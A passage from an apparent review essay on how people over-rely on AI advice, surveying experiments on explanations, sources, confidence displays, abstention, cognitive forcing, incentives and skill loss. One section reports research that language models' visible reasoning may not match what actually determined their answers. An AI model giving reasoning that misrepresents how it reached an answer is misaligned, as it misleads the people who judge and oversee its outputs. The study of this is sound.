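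For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the correct answer each time, noticed these obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

*AutoAnalysis*, the later of Vaccaro and colleagues' two meta-analyses, covers generative AI and found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers. The results above also affect how to interpret this finding, because if the AI is usually right, explanations can produce such gains just by persuading people to accept its answers.

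### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier explanations failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. If someone must answer a question about a passage, reading an AI's argument may take as long as reading the passage. In their account, people weigh the effort a task takes against what they gain by getting it right, so they will check an AI's answer when the explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone and the reward justifies the remaining effort.

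A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a person earns a reward B for a right answer, the AI is right with probability p, solving the problem alone takes effort s, and checking the AI's answer takes effort c. To keep things simple, assume that checking always reveals an error and that solving always gives the right answer. The three options are then worth:

accept the AI's answer: p × B

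check it, and solve the problem only if it is wrong: B − c − (1 − p) × s

solve the problem alone: B − s

Checking is better than accepting when c < (1 − p) × (B − s). The table applies this to a maze with a reward of 50 cents and an AI that is right 80% of the time, with effort also valued in cents.

| | Accept | Check | Solve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, AI's path highlighted (s = 4, c = 3) | 40 | 46.2 | 46 |
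| Hard maze, AI's path highlighted (s = 30, c = 3) | 40 | 41 | 20 |
| Hard maze, AI's path written in words (s = 30, c = 15) | 40 | 29 | 20 |

In the easy maze, people have no reason to accept the AI's answer blindly even without an explanation, so highlighting the path changes little. In the hard maze, they would do best to accept the answer blindly unless they can see the highlighted path. A path described in words ("left, up, right…") is too tiring to follow. If the reward falls to one cent, checking is not worthwhile in any of these mazes.

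Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes like these. Participants had to pick the correct exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. Highlighting the path led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the smallest (10 by 10). Describing the path in writing worked no better than giving no explanation. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also made people accept fewer wrong answers. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

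The researchers expected highlighting to help in medium mazes too, but it had no clear effect there. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough. This is possible, but without a way to measure in advance how much effort a task takes, the same explanation could be given whenever an expected benefit doesn't appear.

The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer to a maze came with a visible flaw, which anyone who followed the path would find. Most questions lack this feature. An explanation of a wrong answer about tax law, for example, may contain no such flaw, or one that only a tax lawyer would recognise.

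Over-reliance is harder to reduce when the AI is more accurate, because people gain less by checking its answers. In the hard maze, checking is worthwhile for someone who would do it for less than 4 cents. If the AI were right 98% of the time, that limit would fall to 0.4 cents. As an AI makes fewer mistakes, people will therefore check its answers only if checking becomes easier or the stakes rise.

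### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers by default, and many also provide links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features on 308 people, who answered factual questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the right answer half the time. The last two columns below combine the results into overall accuracy for an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time, assuming that people would respond to it as they did to Theta.

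| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found with simpler AI. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. When the AI is wrong half the time, sources alone do slightly better than sources with an explanation, but when it is more accurate, the extra agreement explanations produce is mostly useful.

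People often agreed with Theta's wrong answers even when they saw only the answer. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

People clicked on a source for only 22–28% of the answers that had them, so links may reassure people without leading them to check anything. Some participants treated sources as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave none. But clicks could account for the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. When answers came without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, and people clicked on a source for 28% of those answers. If sources affected only the people who clicked, about 36 in every 100 clicks would have turned an acceptance into a rejection. People also spent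 half a minute longer on wrong answers that had sources, and 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its sources contradicted it. The researchers found that the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, which users of an ordinary chatbot cannot take for granted.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This is consistent with people reading explanations and acting on flaws they notice. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions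 may have made people doubtful.

### Putting the evidence on the same page

If few people open links, designers could put the evidence where people are already looking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to reveal the documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

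| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Across the groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. That is far more reading than Theta's links produced. This may be partly because fact-checking invites people to look at evidence, but a box that opens in place is also easier to use than a link to a long web page.

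The explanations did not reliably change how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong, but people who had explanations opened less of the evidence. The explanations quoted the documents and described how each passage related to the verdict, so they may have saved people effort without misleading them more often. Some participants said they caught mistakes when an explanation did not match the evidence.

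Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence lets people judge AI output more critically. The results fit this, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The task was also made easier by letting participants reject a verdict without supplying their own. They declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts, which would slow down a real newsroom.

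Evidence can mislead as well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged reliability by other signs, such as whether a document contained statistics. Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation could support a false claim with cherry-picked evidence, and that people would find this harder to notice in long documents.

### Confidence in words

The way a model words its answer also affects how sure people are of it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to them. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to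 reflect the model's internal confidence, which the usual wording did not convey, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

People respond strongly to how an AI words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". But people don't always interpret a phrase as its writer might expect. They relied less on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) than on those that began with the plainer "I would answer it's" (68%).

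Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether phrases expressing an AI's uncertainty help people decide. Most of the 404 participants answered medical questions with a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and the rest answered without it. When the AI's answers sometimes began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers than people who saw no such phrases. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

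This result seems odd at first because the researchers had added the phrases at random. An answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other, so people couldn't use the phrase to tell which answers to doubt. The most likely explanation is that it prompted them to look elsewhere, since they could use links and other resources. If so, the phrase would help less where people have nothing else to consult. People might also learn to ignore it if it appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones.

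### Confidence in numbers

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. Calibration matters but isn't sufficient. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person working alone is right on 70% of any group of those cases.

| Scores the AI shows | What the person does | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "80%" for every case | Follows the AI every time | 80 |
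| "98%" for 50 cases (49 right), "62%" for the other 50 (31 right) | Follows the AI on the first 50 and decides the rest alone | 49 + 35 = 84 |
| The same two scores, attached to the wrong groups | Follows the AI on the 50 cases where it is weaker and decides the rest alone | 31 + 35 = 66 |

The scores in the first two rows are well calibrated, but only those in the second row help the person tell which answers to doubt. In the last row, the scores are misleading, so a person who uses them sensibly does worse than they would alone.

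Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how an AI's confidence scores affected 184 people solving logic puzzles. AI advice with well-calibrated scores raised their accuracy by 20%, while advice with miscalibrated scores raised it by about 2%, which could be due to chance. People accepted wrong answers when the AI showed high confidence and rejected right ones when it showed low confidence. Participants also found the AI more useful when its confidence was high, which gives companies a reason to make their systems sound sure.

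People can misjudge even a good confidence score. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers saw calibrated probabilities and still gave the confident ones too little weight. Showing uncertainty in more detail can also go with more agreement with the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for each token (usually a word or part of one), each stated relation, and the whole output. Participants who saw it by token agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their own answers than those who saw it by relation, but they were no more confident in the AI's answers than the other groups.

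### When the AI declines to answer

If an AI declines to answer questions it is unsure about, people don't have to interpret a confidence score. In the example above, if the AI answered only the 50 cases it was surest of, the person would still get 84 right, provided they worked out the others as carefully as usual.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI's abstaining affects people's response to its later advice. It analyses data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, answering once before the AI's advice and once after. The AI always gave advice to roughly half of the participants, and showed the others "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

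| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows is unlikely to be due to chance, though the fall among everyone else might be. Among the self-rated experts, the AI's abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted its advice on decisions they had first got wrong. Acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later among those who always received advice, but rose from 61% to 67% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. Self-rated skill predicted how people responded to abstention, but their actual performance on the questions did not.

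Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. Irritation may also have played a role. Where one group saw "No advice available", the AI advised the other group to choose a good option that was no better than another, even if they had already chosen that other option. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements made experts less receptive, but this check relied on a small group.

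The experiment can't show whether abstaining protects people from wrong answers, which is the main reason for having an AI abstain, because the AI's advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random. They told participants, however, that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial. The results do suggest that an abstaining AI could lose some influence over the people who depend on it most.

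### Visible reasoning

Many current models generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and some products show it, or a summary of it, as the AI's "thinking". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display invites people to defer. Their paper reasons roughly as follows:

1. The text resembles a person thinking, with assumptions, second thoughts and conclusions.
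2. Readers therefore tend to see the system as something that can understand and judge.
3. If they also believe that it knows more than they do, they have a reason to let it decide.
4. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.
5. So people may defer because of a display that is poor evidence of sound judgement.

Researchers have tested the fourth step, and Lack and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's stated reasoning did not match what determined its answer. The second and third steps are less well supported. Lack and colleagues argue for them without running an experiment, and they accept that visible reasoning need not increase deference. The closest evidence comes from two studies that did not show people a model's chain of reasoning. Theta's explanations increased agreement with wrong answers, and in Jones and colleagues' experiment a conversation persuaded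 more people than a one-line message. A direct test would give people the same right and wrong answers with the full reasoning, with a summary, or with neither, and measure how often they accepted each.

Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This goes further than their argument supports. A highlighted path through a maze shows that an exit is correct whether or not the AI found it that way, and a reader can verify a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone discovered it. Whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer matters more when the question is about the system itself, such as whether a bank's AI refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode. Long reasoning takes time to read, so it can fail for the same reason as the written maze paths, even if it includes every step.

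### When a display helps

These mixed results best fit the idea that a display helps when it makes wrong answers look different from right ones and people can see the difference with much less effort than doing the task themselves. Calibrated scores, blue paths through walls and explanations that contradict themselves all meet this condition. A fluent argument for whatever the AI answered does not, so it mostly changes how often people agree with the AI. The random "I'm not sure" phrases didn't meet the condition either, but they still helped, probably by sending people to sources that did.

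Apart from the maze experiments, few of these studies deliberately varied how much effort checking took, so the condition is still partly an explanation after the fact. Researchers could test it on language models by giving people the same source as a link, a quoted passage, or a passage with the decisive sentence marked. If the condition holds, people should accept wrong answers less often at each step, and right answers at least as often. Some questions have no decisive sentence to mark. If the tenant's lease doesn't mention notice and the answer depends on how a court would read the law, no display can make checking easy, and the tenant has to rely on the AI's track record or ask someone else.

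## When the AI speaks and how much effort it asks

Designers can also change when people see an AI's advice, or what they must do before accepting it, without changing the advice itself. Timing matters because of anchoring, the tendency for a person's judgement to stay close to an answer they saw early on. Suppose the tenant reads "one month" before opening the lease. They will probably look for a clause that mentions one month, find clause 8, and stop. If they read the lease first, they might notice that clause 8 covers the landlord's notice and that clause 11 requires tenants to give two months.

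Anchoring on the AI's answer helps when the answer is right, because it shortens the search. Delaying the answer is therefore useful only if it leads people to reject wrong advice more often without rejecting too much right advice. Otherwise, people rely on the AI less but don't get better at judging when to follow it.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means building in a step that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions:

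- **Answer first:** people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and its suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask for the advice:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing something else. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The results for the choice of ingredient were as follows:

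| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another. Taken together, they reduced how often people accepted wrong advice by 16 percentage points, but these people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI did.

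Overall accuracy barely changed, so people with forcing must have lost some right answers on the meals where the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe forcing as having reduced reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If people had ignored the AI more often at random, a gain of 19 points on the meals it got wrong would have lowered their accuracy on the others by about 23 points. It fell by only about five, which suggests that forcing helped people tell right advice from wrong. This is a rough estimate, and it applies only to the choice of ingredient. When the researchers scored the ingredient and its replacement together, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

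Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing as a change in how much effort is required. That fits the design in which people answer first especially well, because someone who has already worked out an answer can't save that work by copying the AI's.

### Who benefits, and who dislikes it

According to the abstract of *To Trust or to Think*, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the detailed results are weaker evidence for this. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust at 3.7 with forcing and 3.9 without it, and their wish to use the system often at 3.6 with forcing and 3.8 without it. Both differences could be due to chance, though people clearly found the forced versions more complex. The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a system less did better when it was wrong. Forcing may have annoyed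 these people, but they may also have liked the system less because they noticed its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. With forcing, the first group accepted wrong advice 57% of the time instead of 77%. The second group's rate fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop could be due to chance. On the full decision, only the first group clearly improved when the AI was wrong. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the groups. The evidence is suggestive, because they did not report a direct test of whether the two groups' gains differed, and both groups got better at finding the right ingredient. Only the people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly trusted and liked the forced versions less.

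### Later tests of forcing

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Some designers combine forcing with a partial explanation, which leaves people to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites another experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions. This would make sense if people catch errors by seeing them, because a partial solution may leave out the error. For example, if only half of a path through a maze is highlighted, the highlighting may stop just before the wall that the full path crosses.

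Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

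The abstract reports that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. It did beat the "what if" exercise, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no exercise reliably beat clicking "Proceed", either on over-reliance or accuracy. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences among people and tasks, instead associated the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback. That analysis also reversed the raw difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

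If the advantage of the assumptions exercise is real, it would mean that people got better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, since that group also had the lowest rate of rejecting sound drafts. Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, although the people who did it missed the most errors.

### Person first or AI first

The answer-first design is the easiest to add to professional work. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results and could then revise it.

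The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on an X-ray, so comparing them tests whether the triangle anchored radiologists' judgments. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Radiologists who answered first reported 40% and 25%. The triangle therefore influenced radiologists more when they saw it before answering. Nearly all of this extra influence was on findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

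The next table covers the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, where the correct answer is most certain.

| | AI first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |

Answering first reduced agreement with the AI in both cases, so it mostly lowered reliance. The differences were small, and the study included few radiologists. Across all findings, the radiologists were 91% accurate when the AI answered first and 90% accurate when they answered first, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment had a similar result.

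Radiologists who had answered first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them. They may have anchored on their own answer instead of the AI's, because people who have recorded an answer have a reason to defend it. De Brito Duarte and Campos similarly warn in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that forcing may reduce some biases and make others worse. The radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A hospital that has people answer first might therefore ask them to get a second opinion on important disagreements with the AI.

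### An AI that asks instead of telling

An AI can also put its point as a question, which leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. Suppose crime rose after a new shelter opened, and someone argues that the shelter caused the increase. The AI could explain that one event following another does not prove that the first caused the second, or it could ask, "If crime rose after the shelter opened, does it follow that the shelter caused it?"

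*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches in an experiment where 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. Because the AI was always correct, the experiment shows that questions can convey good advice well, but not whether they help people resist bad advice. A leading question based on a mistake could mislead someone while letting them feel they had reached the conclusion themselves. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique as a way to promote critical thinking, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

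Experts may find an AI's questions too obvious. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a prototype that displayed questions beside its forecasts of how well three treatments for back pain would work. The questions included whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant and whether the forecast had changed the doctor's initial judgement.

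The specialists generally thought that such questions would not help them reflect much, because they already considered these factors or thought them unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for teaching new doctors the system's limits. For example, the system takes account of previous surgery, but an operation from 20 years ago may no longer matter. These were interviews about a prototype, so they can't show whether the questions changed anyone's reliance. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few of the questions mentioned information missing from the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels.

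### Evidence for and against each option

Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that cognitive forcing does not go far enough. Even when people have to wait for the AI's recommendation, the explanation they get covers only the option the AI chose. Miller proposes that the AI recommend nothing and instead supply evidence for and against each option the person decides to consider.

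For the brand memo, the analyst would ask about A and B in turn. The AI might report that B's sales grew fastest, and that a manager attributed most of the growth to a single order. For A, it might report slower growth spread over many customers. The AI would not tell the analyst which brand to defend, and it would show the evidence against B beside the evidence for it.

Bansal and colleagues tested part of Miller's proposal by showing people arguments for the AI's two leading answers. People relied on the AI less but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The test was partial because the AI still recommended an answer and gave no arguments against either one. A closer test would give people the same evidence with and without a recommendation, and count how often they ended up with the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

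The proposal has two likely weaknesses. An AI that overlooked the manager's remark would also leave it out of the evidence it presents. Withholding the recommendation discards useful information when the AI is better than the person at weighing the evidence. If the AI's choice would be right 95% of the time and the analyst's 85%, hiding that choice means ten fewer right answers in every hundred. Miller's design therefore suits decisions where the person knows something the AI doesn't, or where the choice depends on the person's values.

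### Paying people to think

People may skip any of these steps if they gain little by thinking. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, overrode more wrong answers when they had payment and feedback. But paying for accuracy can still reward copying, because someone who copies a right answer earns as much as someone who worked it out, and does so without the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein and colleagues, therefore proposes a bonus for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. With the bonus, a person who wants the best return will accept the AI's answer when

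P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) + (bonus × P(person right) − effort) / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

In the earlier example, with one point to win or lose and effort worth 0.2 points, someone who would be right 80% of the time alone did better by accepting the answer of an AI that was right 71% of the time. A bonus of 0.25 points offsets the effort (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2), so this person now accepts the AI's answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A bonus of 0.5 points is too large, because it raises the threshold to 90% and the person then does better by rejecting the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time.

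Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or identified the image themselves. One group got an ordinary payment for right answers. A second could earn a bonus on every image, and a third only on images where the AI was unsure. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

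| | Ordinary payment | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for solving an image correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p with the bonus, 3p without |
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
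| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but they reduced it most where the AI outperformed people. Under ordinary payment, people accepted the AI's answer 51 percentage points more often where it outperformed them than where they outperformed it. This gap shrank to 39 points with the targeted bonus and 14 with the bonus on every image, so by this measure neither bonus made people better at telling when to rely on the AI.

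The targeted bonus seems to have directed effort to the images where people could contribute most, which is the best result in its favour. However, the reported gain in overall accuracy is tiny (0.09 standard deviations). In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, neither this gain nor the larger one on images where people were better could be distinguished from chance. The paper calls both statistically significant, based on an analysis that weighted some participants more than others.

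The bonus on every image also encouraged people to game the rules by looking at the AI's answer, choosing to solve the image, and entering the same answer to collect the bonus. People in this group chose to solve an image and then matched the AI 45% of the time, compared with 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with ordinary payment. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they copied the AI's answer for the money. Measured reliance therefore fell partly because people who copied the AI were counted as solving the image themselves.

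People with the targeted bonus reported more mental effort and completed fewer images. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under ordinary payment. Paying this bonus would have hurt an employer who wanted more correct decisions per hour, but might have slightly helped one who mainly wanted to avoid errors.

Payment also affects how far the other experiments apply outside the laboratory. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay participants in such studies, notes that the payment scheme can influence the results. Buçinca and colleagues paid everyone $2.50, plus $3 for the best performer in each batch. A doctor who may be held responsible for a mistake has more reason to think without being forced to, but may also be short of time because many patients are waiting.

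### When friction is worth it

The main objection to all these designs is that they take extra time and effort. Waiting 30 seconds for advice on each of 100 scans would take a radiologist 50 minutes. Answering first may add much less time. Veterinary radiologists who did so spent no more time per image than the others, though times varied too much to rule out a modest difference.

People who dislike using an AI system may leave it if they can choose another. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals to tolerate friction in high-stakes work, but expects ordinary users to abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. A company that added a compulsory pause to its chat assistant might lose its users to a competitor.

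Friction can also make people reject good advice, and this matters more as AI improves. By the estimate above, forcing in the meal experiment raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. People might respond differently to a better AI, but a designer can't assume that a step that helped with a weak system will help with a strong one.

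Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only where doing so is likely to improve the decision. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of 80 cases and on 60% of another 20, and its confidence scores distinguish the two groups. Under the same assumptions, forcing people to think about all 100 cases would lose between two and three right answers, while forcing them to think about only the 20 uncertain cases would gain about one.

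Targeted forcing doesn't help doctors catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. A hospital could also have doctors answer first on a small random sample of the confident cases. This would catch only a few of those mistakes, but the hospital would learn how much weight to give its doctors' disagreement with the AI.

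## What happens to skill and persistence when the AI is gone

Making people think before they see an AI's answer slows them down at first. Part of the benefit may come later, if they keep or learn a skill they would otherwise have lost or never learned. To find out, researchers test for cognitive dependence by comparing people who have just had the AI taken away with similar people who never had it.

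### Worse than before, or worse than without AI?

Comparing people's work with the AI to their work without it is easier, but it can be badly misleading. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high school students. One was a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and the other used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Students practised mathematics problems with one of the tutors, or with only their books and notes, and then took an exam without any help. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

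| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who practiced with the hint-giving tutor scored half as much on the exam, which they took without it, as they had in practice. They still did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI, so the drop reflects only how much the tutor had helped them during practice. Students who practiced with the plain chatbot had a smaller drop but scored 5.4 points (17%) lower on the exam than the students without AI.

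People may do worse without an AI they have been using because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or stopped trying. A driver who gets lost without satellite navigation after years of using it may have forgotten a route they once knew. They may have had the device since they moved to the city and never learned the streets. Or they may be able to work out the route from a map but not want to make the effort. Researchers who test people only after removing the tool can't tell these cases apart. A test from before the person used the AI would distinguish a lost skill from one that was never learned. To find out whether people have just stopped trying, researchers can count skipped questions or pay for right answers.

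### Fifteen minutes with an AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on giving up, from three experiments with 1,222 people. In Experiment 1, people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants had to do the last three problems alone as a test. The control group did all 15 problems without AI. Everyone saw the solution after a mistake and could skip problems. Skipping did not reduce anyone's pay, and the researchers used how often people skipped to measure persistence.

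Experiment 2 repeated this with a better design, and Experiment 3 used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The last row of the table shows the number of problems people solved divided by the number they did not skip.

| Test without AI | Experiment 1: fractions | Experiment 2: fractions | Experiment 3: reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
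| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Solved if not skipped, AI versus control | 71% versus 83% | 79% versus 83% | 83% versus 90% |

Experiment 1 probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve three without understanding fractions. This rule and failed attention checks removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members. If the excluded people would have solved one test problem in ten, including them all would shrink the gap from 17 percentage points to about two.

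Liu and colleagues point out this bias, and in Experiment 2 they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. This removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that participants had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, or about one fewer solved problem for every six people. This gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), and a seven-point gap remained among people who had solved all three problems on the first test. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

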